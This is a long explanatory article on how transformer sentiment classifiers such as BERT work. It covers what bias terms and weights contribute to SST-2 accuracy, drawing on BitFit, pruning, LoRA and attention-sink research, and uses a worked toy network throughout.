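# Transformers that classify sentiment: what their weights and biases contribute to accuracy, and what attribution methods reveal

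## What is a sentiment classifier made of, and what can be measured in it?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion in a text, such as a film review, as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. Most of the classifiers that researchers study today are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that turns each word into a list of numbers (a vector), updates each vector layer by layer using the others, and then computes an output.

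Training determines the network's parameters, which are its weights and bias terms. A weight is a learned number that multiplies an input or an intermediate result. A bias term is a learned number that the network adds regardless of the input ("bias" here does not mean prejudice). The intermediate results are called activations, and the network computes them anew for each text.

### From a review to a label

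BERT, a transformer from Google, is the usual reference design, and newer models of its type keep its basic structure. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described two sizes. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers, about 110 million parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose it receives the review "The film is not good."

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into pieces. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (Munikar, Shakya and Shrestha, 2019) gives the example of "playing", which becomes "play" and "ing". The tokenizer also adds a classification marker at the start and a separator at the end, so the review's five words and full stop become eight tokens.

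Each token then gets a starting vector, or embedding, which is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for its text segment. These vectors are rows in tables whose entries count as weights, because looking up a row is the same as multiplying it by 1 and all the others by 0. A sentiment task has only one segment, so the network adds the same segment vector to every token of every review. The segment vector therefore acts like a bias term, though counts of bias terms usually leave it out.

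Each of the 12 layers then applies attention. For every token vector x, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, each with its own weight matrix and bias terms. The query, for instance, is W·x + b. BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads", with 64 numbers per query. To update the vector at "good", a head takes the dot product of the query of "good" with the key of each of the eight tokens and divides each result by 8 (the square root of 64). The softmax function then turns the eight results into shares that add up to 1, by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The head's output at "good" is the average of the eight values, weighted by these shares. If "not" gets a large share, information about the negation enters the vector at "good". Researchers call the shares "attention weights", an unfortunate name, since they are activations and change with every text.

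Another weight matrix, also with bias terms, mixes the outputs of the 12 heads, and the layer adds the result to its input vector. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned gain (a weight) and adds a learned shift (a bias term). The feed-forward part processes each token separately. One matrix expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, a function called GELU pushes most negative numbers close to zero, and a second matrix brings the vector back to 768. The layer adds the feed-forward part's input to its output and normalises again.

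Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021), in *BitFit*, wrote these steps out as formulas with every parameter marked. The widths of BERT-base then give the counts for one layer:

| Step | Weights | Bias terms |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | 1,769,472 | 2,304 |
| Mixing of the heads | 589,824 | 768 |
| First normalisation | 768 | 768 |
| Feed-forward, expanding | 2,359,296 | 3,072 |
| Feed-forward, contracting | 2,359,296 | 768 |
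| Second normalisation | 768 | 768 |
| One layer in all | 7,079,424 | 8,448 |

The twelve layers hold about 85 million weights and 101,376 bias terms, and most of the remaining parameters are word embeddings. This agrees with Ben-Zaken and colleagues, who report that bias terms make up 0.09% of BERT-base and 0.08% of the larger model. One in eleven of the bias terms belongs to the keys and has no effect on the output. The key biases shift every query-key product for a given query by the same amount, and softmax cancels any shift common to all of them. Consistent with this, Ben-Zaken and colleagues saw no change in the key biases when they trained the model further.

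After the last layer, the classification head takes only the vector at the classification marker, which by then can hold information from the whole review. The head is a matrix with one row per label, so it has 1,536 weights for two labels. Devlin and colleagues' formula has no bias term here, though many implementations add one per label. The head produces one number for "positive" and one for "negative", and softmax turns the pair into probabilities. The model's score is the first number minus the second, which equals the log-odds of "positive", ln(p/(1 − p)). The model labels the review "positive" if the score is above zero. A score of 2 corresponds to an 88% probability of "positive", a score of −1 to 27%, and a score of 0 to 50%.

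The parameters get their values in two stages. Pretraining uses unlabelled text, which for BERT was about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, and the main task is to predict hidden words. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. The standard recipe adjusts all the parameters, including the new ones in the head, and took Devlin and colleagues at most an hour on a single cloud processor for any of their tasks. Fine-tuning is necessary because, as they note, the vector at the marker is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until then. Training the bias terms alone achieves much of what full fine-tuning does.

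### Two datasets, and how well models do on them

Most of the evidence on sentiment classifiers comes from film reviews. SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, is one of the nine tasks in *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark for comparing language models. According to *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), SST-2 has 67,349 training examples, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Positive examples make up 55.8% of the training set and 50.9% of the validation set, so always answering "positive" would get about half of the validation set right. The organisers keep the test labels hidden.

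The SST-2 training set must include phrases as well as whole sentences, although Wang and colleagues describe the task as one of whole sentences. By Munikar and colleagues' count, the treebank contains only 11,855 sentences, too few to fill the training set, but 215,154 labelled texts when the phrases inside those sentences are included. The SST-2 page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, shows a typical item, "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative. A model fine-tuned on SST-2 is therefore trained directly on the sentiment of fragments, which matters when studying how it combines "not" with "good".

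The IMDb dataset consists of full reviews, and Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* provides 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a copy of the dataset's documentation, explains how they were selected. Half of the reviews are positive. Negative reviews rate the film at most 4 out of 10 and positive ones at least 7, so lukewarm reviews are missing and the task is easier than it would be with all the reviews on the site. No film appears in both the training and test sets, which prevents a model from scoring well by memorising which titles and characters go with good ratings, although the same actor can still appear in both.

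On SST-2, current BERT-type models reach about 96% accuracy. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists ModernBERT, a 2024 redesign of BERT, at 96.0% and its larger version at 97.1%, and *ModernELECTRA* (2026) still uses the 96.0% figure for comparison. For Ettin, a newer family, *UltraBERT* (2026) gives 95.8% with 149 million parameters and 96.7% with 395 million. Its own repeat of the evaluation gave 95.4% and 96.7%. The original BERT models reached 93.5% and 94.9% in 2018, but those scores are from the hidden test set, so the comparison is not exact.

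I would not read much into the decimals, because the validation set has only 872 examples. A model at 96.0% gets 35 of them wrong, two fewer than a model at 95.8%. Sampling error alone gives a margin of about 1.3 points either way. Researchers also tend to choose their training settings by results on these same examples, which raises the scores a little (*ModernELECTRA* reports the best of several runs for its own models). IMDb's 25,000 test reviews would shrink the margin to about 0.2 points at the same accuracy, but IMDb is not part of GLUE, so the GLUE tables that developers publish for new encoders don't include it.

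### Fine-tuned and prompted models

A general-purpose language model can also label sentiment when asked to. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) sent product reviews one at a time to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions to answer "positive" or "negative" in a single word. This procedure changes no parameters and uses no classification head. The model computes probabilities for the next token, as it does for any text, and a program reads the label from the answer. With the experiment's default settings, the answer involves a random draw, so the same review can in principle get different labels on different runs.

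Fine-tuning is still useful despite the success of prompted models. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a GPT model labelled 91% of SST-2 examples correctly with a basic prompt, and a Gemini model labelled 85% correctly. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised these scores to 93% and 91%, and the best result with any prompting technique was 95%. With the basic prompt, the Gemini model recognised 99% of the negative examples but only 72% of the positive ones. Its errors seem to come from placing the boundary between the labels differently from the human annotators, rather than from being unable to tell praise from criticism.

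*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes a larger trial in which 12 prompted models, including GPT-5-chat and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, classified 10,000 of the IMDb test reviews. To choose models whose answers work well in combination, it measured each model's accuracy and how strongly the models' results correlate.

Results in other languages are mixed. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that fine-tuned BERT models did better on Turkish, but in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025), most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one. In *NEPSEE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on Nepali sentences by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the confidence interval (−0.015 to 0.051) includes zero, so the lead is not clear. The survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) cites a comparison on 26 datasets in which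 prompted models did well on simple sentiment tasks and fell behind small fine-tuned models on complex ones, but outperformed them where labelled examples were scarce.

Access to the model matters more than these differences for anyone who wants to know how a label comes about. Researchers can run a fine-tuned BERT on their own computers and inspect and change every weight, bias term and activation. A commercial model behind an interface returns only a word. Openly published language models fall in between. They have no sentiment head, but researchers can study the log-odds of the token "positive" against the token "negative" as a score.

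### A network small enough to compute by hand

Even BERT-base is far too large to follow number by number. The following network has five parameters:

score = 2·ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5) − 1

Here x1 is 1 if the word "good" occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, and x2 is defined the same way for "not". ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. BERT uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The weights are 1 (on x1), −2 (on x2) and 2 (on the output of ReLU). The bias terms are 0.5 and −1. The output of ReLU, the hidden value, is the only activation between input and score.

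| Text contains | x1 | x2 | Before ReLU | Hidden value | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | positive |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | negative |
| "not" only | 0 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | −1 | negative |
| neither word | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | undecided |

The network handles negation crudely. The word "not" switches the hidden value off, and "good" then makes no difference. The network has no attention or normalisation, and it ignores word order. Two of its five parameters are bias terms, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in BERT, so it can show what a bias term does but not how much bias terms matter in a real model.

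### Four kinds of evidence

Accuracy is the share of test texts that get the right label. It depends only on which side of zero each score falls. The formula x1 − 2·x2, with no ReLU and no bias terms, gives scores of 1, −1, −2 and 0 for the four cases. These scores produce the same labels as the other network, so the two networks always have the same accuracy.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations while the network's parameters stay fixed. In the toy network, a probe on the hidden value can detect "not" without error, since the value is 0 when the word occurs and at least 0.5 when it does not. No probe can reliably detect "good" from this value, because "not good" and "not" alone both produce a 0. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether later steps of the network use it.

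Attribution divides the score of a single prediction among words, components or parameters. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for words, run the classifier on many altered copies of a sentence. LIME removes or replaces words, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simpler model to the results (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025, *PLEX*). Many methods measure scores relative to a baseline, such as the empty text. In the toy network, the empty text scores 0 and "not good" scores −1, so the shares of "not" and "good" should add up to −1, but there are several reasonable ways to divide it between them.

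Intervention means changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. It is the most direct test of whether a part matters. Ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralises a part. Setting the toy's hidden value to 0 lowers the score for "good" from 2 to −1 and gives every other text −1 too, so the network classifies every text as negative. Replacing the hidden value with its average over the four cases, 0.5, gives every text a score of 0, which is neither positive nor negative. Both versions remove the differences between texts, but they produce different scores because an ablation result always depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing part.

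Activation patching takes the replacement from a real run. The researcher runs the network on one text, stores an activation, and copies it into the run on another text. In the toy model, the hidden value for "good" is 1.5. Copying it into the run on "not good" moves the score from −1 to 2, although the input still contains "not". This had to happen because everything that affects the toy model's score passes through that one number. In BERT-base, the eight tokens of "The film is not good." give 96 vectors to copy, one per token after each of the 12 layers. If patching some of these vectors moves the score and patching others does not, that helps to narrow down where the network combines "not" with "good".

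## How much of the accuracy depends on the weights, and how much on the bias terms?

Some experiments train a few of a pretrained model's parameters, keep the rest fixed, and measure the accuracy. Others overwrite or delete some of the parameters in a trained classifier. The results can seem to contradict each other. If only its bias terms and head are trained on sentiment, a BERT model can match a fully fine-tuned one, but it still uses its 85 million pretrained weights on every review.

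### Training some parameters and freezing the rest

The best-known experiment in partial training is BitFit, from 2021. Ben-Zaken and colleagues froze BERT's weights and trained only the bias terms and the new classification head. For comparison, they also trained smaller groups of bias terms, and random sets of parameters equal in number to the full set of bias terms. They drew these random sets from the whole model, either one parameter at a time or as complete rows and columns of the matrices.

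The table shows results for BERT-base on the validation data, averaged over five runs. On SST-2, full fine-tuning beats the frozen encoder by 10.3 points. "Gap closed" is the share of those points each version recovers.

| Trained in addition to the head | Share of parameters | SST-2 accuracy | Gap closed | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen encoder) | 0% | 81.7 | 0% | 62.1 |
| Query bias terms | 0.01% | 89.6 | 77% | 76.6 |
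| Random single parameters | 0.09% | 90.5 | 85% | 78.5 |
| Random rows and columns | 0.09% | 91.0 | 90% | 79.5 |
| Bias terms of the expanding feed-forward step | 0.03% | 91.1 | 91% | 80.0 |
| Query and expanding-step bias terms | 0.04% | 91.2 | 92% | 81.1 |
| All bias terms | 0.09% | 92.1 | 101% | 82.4 |
| All parameters | 100% | 92.0 | 100% | 82.3 |

Always answering "positive" would score 50.9%. Full fine-tuning adds 41.1 points to that, and training only a head on top of the frozen BERT encoder adds 30.8, or three quarters as much.

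Training all the bias terms closes the remaining gap, but training randomly chosen parameters closes 85% to 90% of it, so this is weak evidence that bias terms have a special role in sentiment. The random selections consist almost entirely of weights, as does the model. All the bias terms together beat the random single parameters by 1.6 points, or 14 of the 872 validation sentences. This difference is small, though larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.3 points.

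SST-2 is a poor test of which parameters matter. Averaged over GLUE, the bias terms score 3.9 points higher than the random single parameters (82.4 against 78.5), and on RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) they score 9.4 points higher. Among the nine scores in that average, only QQP (detecting duplicate questions) shows a difference as small as SST-2's. The difference is clearest on two tasks with little training data, RTE and MRPC (recognising paraphrases), where random parameters close less than half of the gap. On the other tasks they close between 81% and 91% of it, similar to SST-2.

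A network can learn a task through its bias terms, even though they are the same for every text. The toy network from the first section shows how. Suppose its hidden bias term were 2 instead of 0.5. Then "not good" would give 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 before ReLU and a score of 1, which is positive. Lowering that one bias term to 0.5 brings the score down to −1 and corrects the label, while "good" stays positive. The weight of −2 on "not" is the same in both cases, but with the higher bias term it is too small to change the label. If that weight were 0, no choice of bias terms could separate "good" from "not good".

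Training the bias terms can change how a network uses the distinctions its weights already make, but cannot add new ones. This fits Ben-Zaken and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mainly exposes knowledge the model gained in pretraining.

Bias-only training (BitFit) falls short on harder or larger tasks. On MNLI (another inference task) and QQP, which have more than 360,000 training examples each, it scores 1.5 to 3.1 points below full fine-tuning of BERT-base. The two methods have equal GLUE averages only because BitFit does slightly better on several of the small tasks. *Unfreeze with Care* (Sun, Khan and colleagues, 2022) applied BitFit to semantic parsing, which means translating a request such as "What's happening in Harvard Square" into a tree of intents and details. BitFit and another light training method both scored well below full fine-tuning, by as much as 20.7 points. Choosing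 between two labels is much easier to learn by adjusting only the bias terms.

### What the bias terms do inside attention

As noted in the first section, softmax cancels the key bias terms. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) derives this algebraically, and the derivation also shows what the query and value bias terms do.

Let x be the vector that the layer is updating, such as the one at "good", and let y₁, y₂ and so on be the vectors of all the tokens in the text. The query is q = W_q·x + b_q, and the key of token i is k_i = W_k·y_i + b_k. Their dot product has two parts:

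q·k_i = q·(W_k·y_i) + q·b_k

The second part contains no i, so it is the same number for every token. Call it c, and call the first part s_i. (The division by 8 that follows makes no difference to the argument.) Softmax then computes the share of token i as

exp(s_i + c) / [exp(s_1 + c) + exp(s_2 + c) + …]

Because exp(s + c) equals exp(s)·exp(c), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. For example, if two tokens have results of 1 and 3, their shares are 12% and 88%. Adding 5 to both results gives 6 and 8, which produce the same shares. The key bias terms could therefore take any values without affecting the output.

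The query bias terms add b_q·(W_k·y_i) to the attention score for token i. This amount depends on token i but not on x, so the query bias terms can raise the share of attention that "not" receives at every position in the sentence.

The value bias terms enter after softmax. The value of token i is W_v·y_i + b_v. If a_i is the share of token i, the head's output is

Σ a_i·(W_v·y_i + b_v) = Σ a_i·(W_v·y_i) + b_v·Σ a_i = Σ a_i·(W_v·y_i) + b_v

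A head's attention shares add up to 1, so it adds the same value bias, b_v, to its output whichever tokens get the attention.

The step that mixes the heads multiplies this constant by a matrix, which gives another constant, and then adds its own bias terms. Adding that second constant to the mixing step's bias terms would therefore let BERT do without value bias terms as well. Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, checked that the two sets of bias terms are also interchangeable in training. They trained OPT-1.3B, an openly published language model, on 1,000 SST-2 examples. Training only the value bias terms gave 93.1% accuracy, and training only the mixing step's bias terms gave 93.0% (averages of five runs).

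The same experiments compared queries, keys and values on 1,000 SST-2 examples. LLaMA2 has no bias terms in attention, so Huang and colleagues added them.

| Model | Only value bias terms | Only query bias terms | Only key bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.8 | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| OPT-1.3B | 93.1 | 72.7 | 53.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | 95.2 | 80.3 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 94.9 | 90.0 | 68.0 |

The OPT results match the algebra closely. These models answer a prompt and have no new head to train, so training only the key bias terms should not change their accuracy. The two models scored 53.5% and 61.2%, the same as with no training. BERT-base gets 77.2% in the last column because its head was also trained. With 11,000 examples, its accuracy rises to 81.6%, almost exactly what Ben-Zaken and colleagues' frozen encoder scored with the full training set.

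The value bias terms give the highest accuracy in every row. In BERT-base, their lead over the query bias terms shrinks as the data grows, and with 11,000 examples they reach 88.1% against 85.8%. Most of the figures in the table come from single runs, and BERT-base's results varied a lot between runs. The value terms were still ahead in the averages over three runs, which were lower, at 83.9% against 75.6%.

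Ben-Zaken and colleagues focused on the query and expanding-step bias terms because these changed most during fine-tuning, and they never tested the value bias terms alone. On SST-2, Huang and colleagues found that the query bias terms change more in size than the value bias terms, but training them gives worse results. This suggests that how much a parameter changes during training is a poor guide to how useful it is.

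The key bias terms do not cancel in every transformer. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating its query and key. As *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) points out, standard implementations rotate the key after adding its bias terms. The product of the query and the rotated bias terms then varies with the token's position, so softmax no longer cancels it. LLaMA2 uses rotary embeddings, so adding a key bias term to it can in principle change its attention weights.

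### Overwriting the bias terms of a finished classifier

Namazifar and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the bias terms in a trained model, a RoBERTa-large classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT with the same basic design. In every layer, they replaced the bias terms of the keys, the queries or the values with random numbers between −5 and 5 and left everything else unchanged.

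| Bias terms replaced | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9644 |
| Keys | 0.9644 |
| Queries | 0.7007 |
| Values | 0.4908 |

The key bias terms had no effect on accuracy, as the derivation predicts. Language models trained from scratch without them did not differ significantly from models trained with them. Leaving them out of BitFit changed the SST-2 accuracy of RoBERTa-large from 95.83% to 95.85%.

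Negative sentences make up 49.1% of the validation set, so a model that labelled every sentence "negative" would score exactly 0.4908, the last figure in the table. The model very likely did this. If so, the accuracy shows only that all the scores fell below zero. Positive sentences may still have scored higher than negative ones on average, and a different cut-off might have recovered part of the accuracy.

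The value bias terms are the same for every text, so they cannot on their own distinguish praise from criticism, and it would be wrong to conclude that they hold half of the model's information about sentiment. Random value bias terms of this size do harm because the attention step adds a large, meaningless constant to every token's vector in all 24 layers. Layer normalisation then divides the vector by its standard deviation, which the constant has inflated, so the part that depends on the text shrinks. Random query bias terms do less damage because they only change how attention is distributed across tokens, and the head's output is still an average of value vectors from the actual text.

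Randomizing a bias term can greatly reduce accuracy even if the term holds no information about how the texts differ. In the toy network, the output bias term is −1. If we replace it with a random number b between −5 and 5, the score is 3 + b for "good" and b for "not good". Both labels are correct only if b is between −3 and 0, which happens in 30% of draws. In the other 70%, the network gives both texts the same label.

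Setting a bias term to zero is a gentler test than replacing it with a large random number. In the toy network it gives these scores:

| Text contains | All parameters intact | Output bias term set to 0 | Hidden bias term set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| "not" and "good" | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| "not" only | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| neither word | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Without the output bias term, every score rises by 1, so moving the cut-off from 0 to 1 would restore every label. Without the hidden bias term, the score for "good" drops from 2 to 1, but the score for "not good" stays at −1 because ReLU gives 0 either way. The three texts that had a label keep it, and the text with neither word goes from undecided to negative.

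Almost every bias term in BERT has a softmax, a GELU or a normalisation step somewhere after it, so the effect of removing the bias depends on the input text.

For RoBERTa-large, Namazifar and colleagues reported accuracy only with the bias terms set to random values, not zero. They tested zeros only on the model before fine-tuning, where they compared its final vectors for 100 Wikipedia sentences. Setting the value bias terms to zero changed no number in those vectors by more than 1, while random values changed some by more than 1 and up to 10. Deleting the value bias terms would therefore probably reduce the classifier's accuracy less than randomizing them, which lowered it to 0.4908.

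### How many weights can a classifier lose?

Pruning means deleting parameters, usually by setting them to zero. Some methods delete single weights, and others remove whole attention heads or neurons. Pruning experiments show that sentiment classifiers can stay accurate without many of their weights, though how many depends on the model and on how the researcher chooses which weights to delete.

*DADP* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small BERT called MiniBERT scored 80.6% on SST-2 after normal training and 80.9%, averaged over three runs, with 96% of its weights removed. Two older pruning methods gave 81.3% and 81.7% with 95% removed. Accuracy dropped sharply when slightly more weights were removed. With 96.9% removed, the average fell to 64.2%, with large differences between runs. With 97.0% removed, accuracy was 50.9%, the score for always answering "positive". Magnitude pruning,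 which deletes the smallest weights, gave 50.9% with only 70% removed.

MiniBERT's 80.6% accuracy is slightly below what a trained head achieves on top of a frozen BERT-base. The experiment therefore shows that a mediocre sentiment classifier needs very few weights, but it provides little evidence about a good one.

In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) switched off entire attention heads in a much stronger model, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, without retraining it. After they removed 96 of its 384 heads, accuracy on SST-2 was between 92.8% and 95.2%, depending on how they selected the heads. After they removed half of the heads, the best selection method kept accuracy at 89.6%. On RTE, removing half of the heads reduced accuracy to 47.3% with every reported method, which is no better than guessing. Removing half of the heads leaves at least 84% of the parameters,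 since most are in the feed-forward layers and the embeddings.

Comparing the selection methods also shows that a head that matters little for predicting words in general may matter a great deal for a particular classifier. At 50%, the method that did best on SST-2 and the researchers' own method preserved RoBERTa-large's ability to predict hidden words almost equally well. On MRPC, however, the model kept an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 81.4 with the first method, while its score collapsed with the second.

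Researchers can remove more of a model's parameters if they allow some retraining. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) removed about 40% of the neurons and heads of a fine-tuned BERT-base in ten rounds, which cut its total parameters by about a quarter, and then retrained it for one more pass through the training data. The drop on SST-2 was moderate, but on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.40. *Train Less, Infer Faster* (2026) combined pruning with fine-tuning. On SST-2, it removed over 40% of the parameters and lost about 4% in accuracy, but on CoLA it could remove only up to 20% without a significant loss.

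A plausible reason for the difference is that many film-review sentences contain several cues to the same label, so a damaged model can miss some and still answer correctly. Whether a sentence is grammatical, however, can depend on a single word ending.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Researchers have also limited how much the weights may change during fine-tuning. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps a pretrained matrix W fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + B·A. For one of BERT-base's 768-by-768 attention matrices, full fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, LoRA adjusts 12,288, or about 2%. The update's rank, here 8, limits the number of independent directions in which the update can change the layer's output.

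Models can reach high accuracy on SST-2 with few trained parameters. *Beyond Higher Rank* (2025) reports that a variant of LoRA with 0.61 million trained parameters brought RoBERTa-base to 93.4%, and another with 1.72 million brought RoBERTa-large to 95.8%. Both counts are about half a percent of the model's size. Huang and colleagues used LoRA with only 1,000 examples and reached 93.6% with OPT-1.3B and 95.6% with LLaMA2-7B. When they trained only the value bias terms, they came within a percentage point of both results with about 30 times fewer trained parameters.

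Bias-only training also does well here. Namazifar and colleagues reported 95.8% for RoBERTa-large with BitFit, the same accuracy as the low-rank result in *Beyond Higher Rank*. The training set-ups differ, so this does not settle which method is better, but SST-2 accuracy gives no reason to think that sentiment classification requires changing the weights in particular.

Other tasks are again more demanding. *Beyond Higher Rank* found that raising LoRA's rank from 8 to 32 improved the GLUE average by about 1 point for RoBERTa-base and 2 points for RoBERTa-large. *LORA-CRAFT* (2026) trained about 40,000 parameters, not counting the head, and RoBERTa-base averaged 84.5 on GLUE, compared with 87.2 for LoRA with 300,000. With RoBERTa-large, the loss was 1 point. *HyperAdapt* (2025) matched full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on a set of GLUE tasks that includes SST-2, while training over 1,700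 times fewer parameters. Larger pretrained models seem to need less adjustment, probably because their weights already contain more of what the task requires.

### What redundancy means

It is tempting to read these results as showing that most of the parameters do nothing. A small change to the toy network shows why that does not follow. The original multiplies its hidden value by 2. Replace the hidden unit with two identical copies and multiply each by 1:

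score = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5) + ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5) − 1

This network gives the same scores as before. If we delete either copy, "good" scores 0.5, and "not good" and "not" each score −1, so all three labels are still correct. Judged by accuracy, each copy seems unnecessary, even though together they contributed all 3 points of the difference between "good" and "not good".

A pruned BERT that keeps its accuracy therefore shows that the remaining weights are sufficient. The deleted weights may have contributed nothing, or they may have duplicated the function of weights that remain. Accuracy also doesn't reflect the fall in the score of "good" from 2 to 0.5, because a classifier can lose much of its margin before any label changes. This may be one reason why pruning seems harmless up to a point and then suddenly ruins the model.

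The same caution applies to partial training. Training only the bias terms, a scattered random set of parameters or a low-rank update can bring BERT-type models close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning on SST-2, so success with any one of them doesn't show that the model stores sentiment there. Each gives training enough freedom to connect the classification head to distinctions that the pretrained network already makes, and many other sets of parameters probably would too.

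### Models without bias terms

ModernBERT reaches its 96% on SST-2 with hardly any bias terms. According to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced the model, its normalisation steps have none, and the only matrix with them is the final one, which predicts hidden words in pretraining and isn't needed for sentiment classification. The paper's stated reason is to leave more of the parameter budget for the matrices, although at BERT's proportions that frees less than 0.1% of it. *m3BERT* (2026), another recent encoder, omits bias terms from attention and the feed-forward parts because they reportedly add little to performance and require extra computation.

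Many generative language models do the same. Llama-2 and Mistral, for example, use a simpler normalisation called RMSNorm. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) explains that RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its numbers and multiplies the result by a learned gain, with no learned shift.

ModernBERT's accuracy shows that a sentiment classifier can be among the best of its type without bias terms, though not that removing them is an improvement, because the model's designers also changed many other things. Yet overwriting the value bias terms of RoBERTa-large reduced its accuracy to chance. Both results make sense if the weights can learn to supply constants when a model is trained without bias terms.

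The simplest way to do this is with an input that never changes. Suppose every text begins with the same marker, represented by an input x0 that always equals 1. The toy network could then compute ReLU(x1 − 2·x2 + 0.5·x0). The 0.5 is now a weight, and the scores are the same as before. A transformer can do the same if all the vectors entering a layer share a component r. Since W·(y + r) = W·y + W·r, the matrix W adds the constant W·r to every result, as a bias term would.

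Large language models contain such constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few activations can be 100,000 times larger than others and have nearly the same value whatever the input. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed dimensions of the vector, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Attention concentrates on these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The sinks' value vectors hardly vary from text to text, so the heads that attend to them add nearly the same values to every token's vector.

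An experiment with GPT-2 supports this interpretation. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an additional learned key and value that any token could attend to, as if they belonged to an extra token. Both the massive activations and the sinks disappeared. GPT-2 already has ordinary bias terms for keys and values, so these evidently could not serve the same purpose. An ordinary value bias term adds the same amount every time, whereas a head can control how much of the constant it adds by attending to a sink more or less strongly.

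*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that massive activations produce nearly constant vectors that persist across layers and work like parameters of the model. Attention sinks act within individual heads, making them attend more to nearby tokens. The two usually occur together because modern transformers normalise a vector before each step instead of after it. When Sun and colleagues removed that feature, the two no longer occurred together.

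*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) extends the idea to the feed-forward parts. In the toy network, the hidden bias term of 0.5 sets the threshold. The paper argues that in transformers, the thresholds come from the weights interacting with a direction that the model carries from layer to layer.

Language models show a similar pattern when they classify sentiment. *When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* examined the individual components of four models, averaging over 15 prompts. On SST-2, 32% to 38% of the components favoured the same label for every text in the test set. Such a component may favour its label more strongly for some reviews than others, but it always pushes the decision in the same direction, much as an output bias term does.

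Most of this evidence comes from models that generate text, and encoders such as ModernBERT may handle constants differently. BERT may also use attention sinks. Huang and colleagues plotted BERT-base's attention for the SST-2 sentence "uneasy mishmash of styles and genres." and found it concentrated on the last token, even though BERT has bias terms in every layer.

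## Where in the network is sentiment represented, and in what form?

In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever reported that a single neuron in a pre-transformer language model tracked the sentiment of a text. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* that this "sentiment neuron" implies a linear representation, meaning that sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Each neuron supplies one number in the activation vector, so it corresponds to one axis of that space. A direction can also be a weighted mix of all the neurons, so a network can represent sentiment without a sentiment neuron.

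Tigges and colleagues searched for such a direction in GPT-2, Pythia and other openly published language models, most of them small by current standards. These models predict the next token and were not fine-tuned on sentiment. Unlike in BERT, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

### How to find a sentiment direction

The search began with template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", in which the adjective and the verb are either both positive or both negative. The researchers recorded the vector at the adjective in each layer and computed a direction from these vectors in five ways:

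- The mean difference is the average vector for positive adjectives minus the average for negative ones.
- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using the labels, and the direction runs from one cluster's centre to the other's.
- Principal component analysis (PCA), also without labels, takes the direction along which the vectors vary most.
- A linear probe learns to separate positive from negative vectors, and its weights give the direction.
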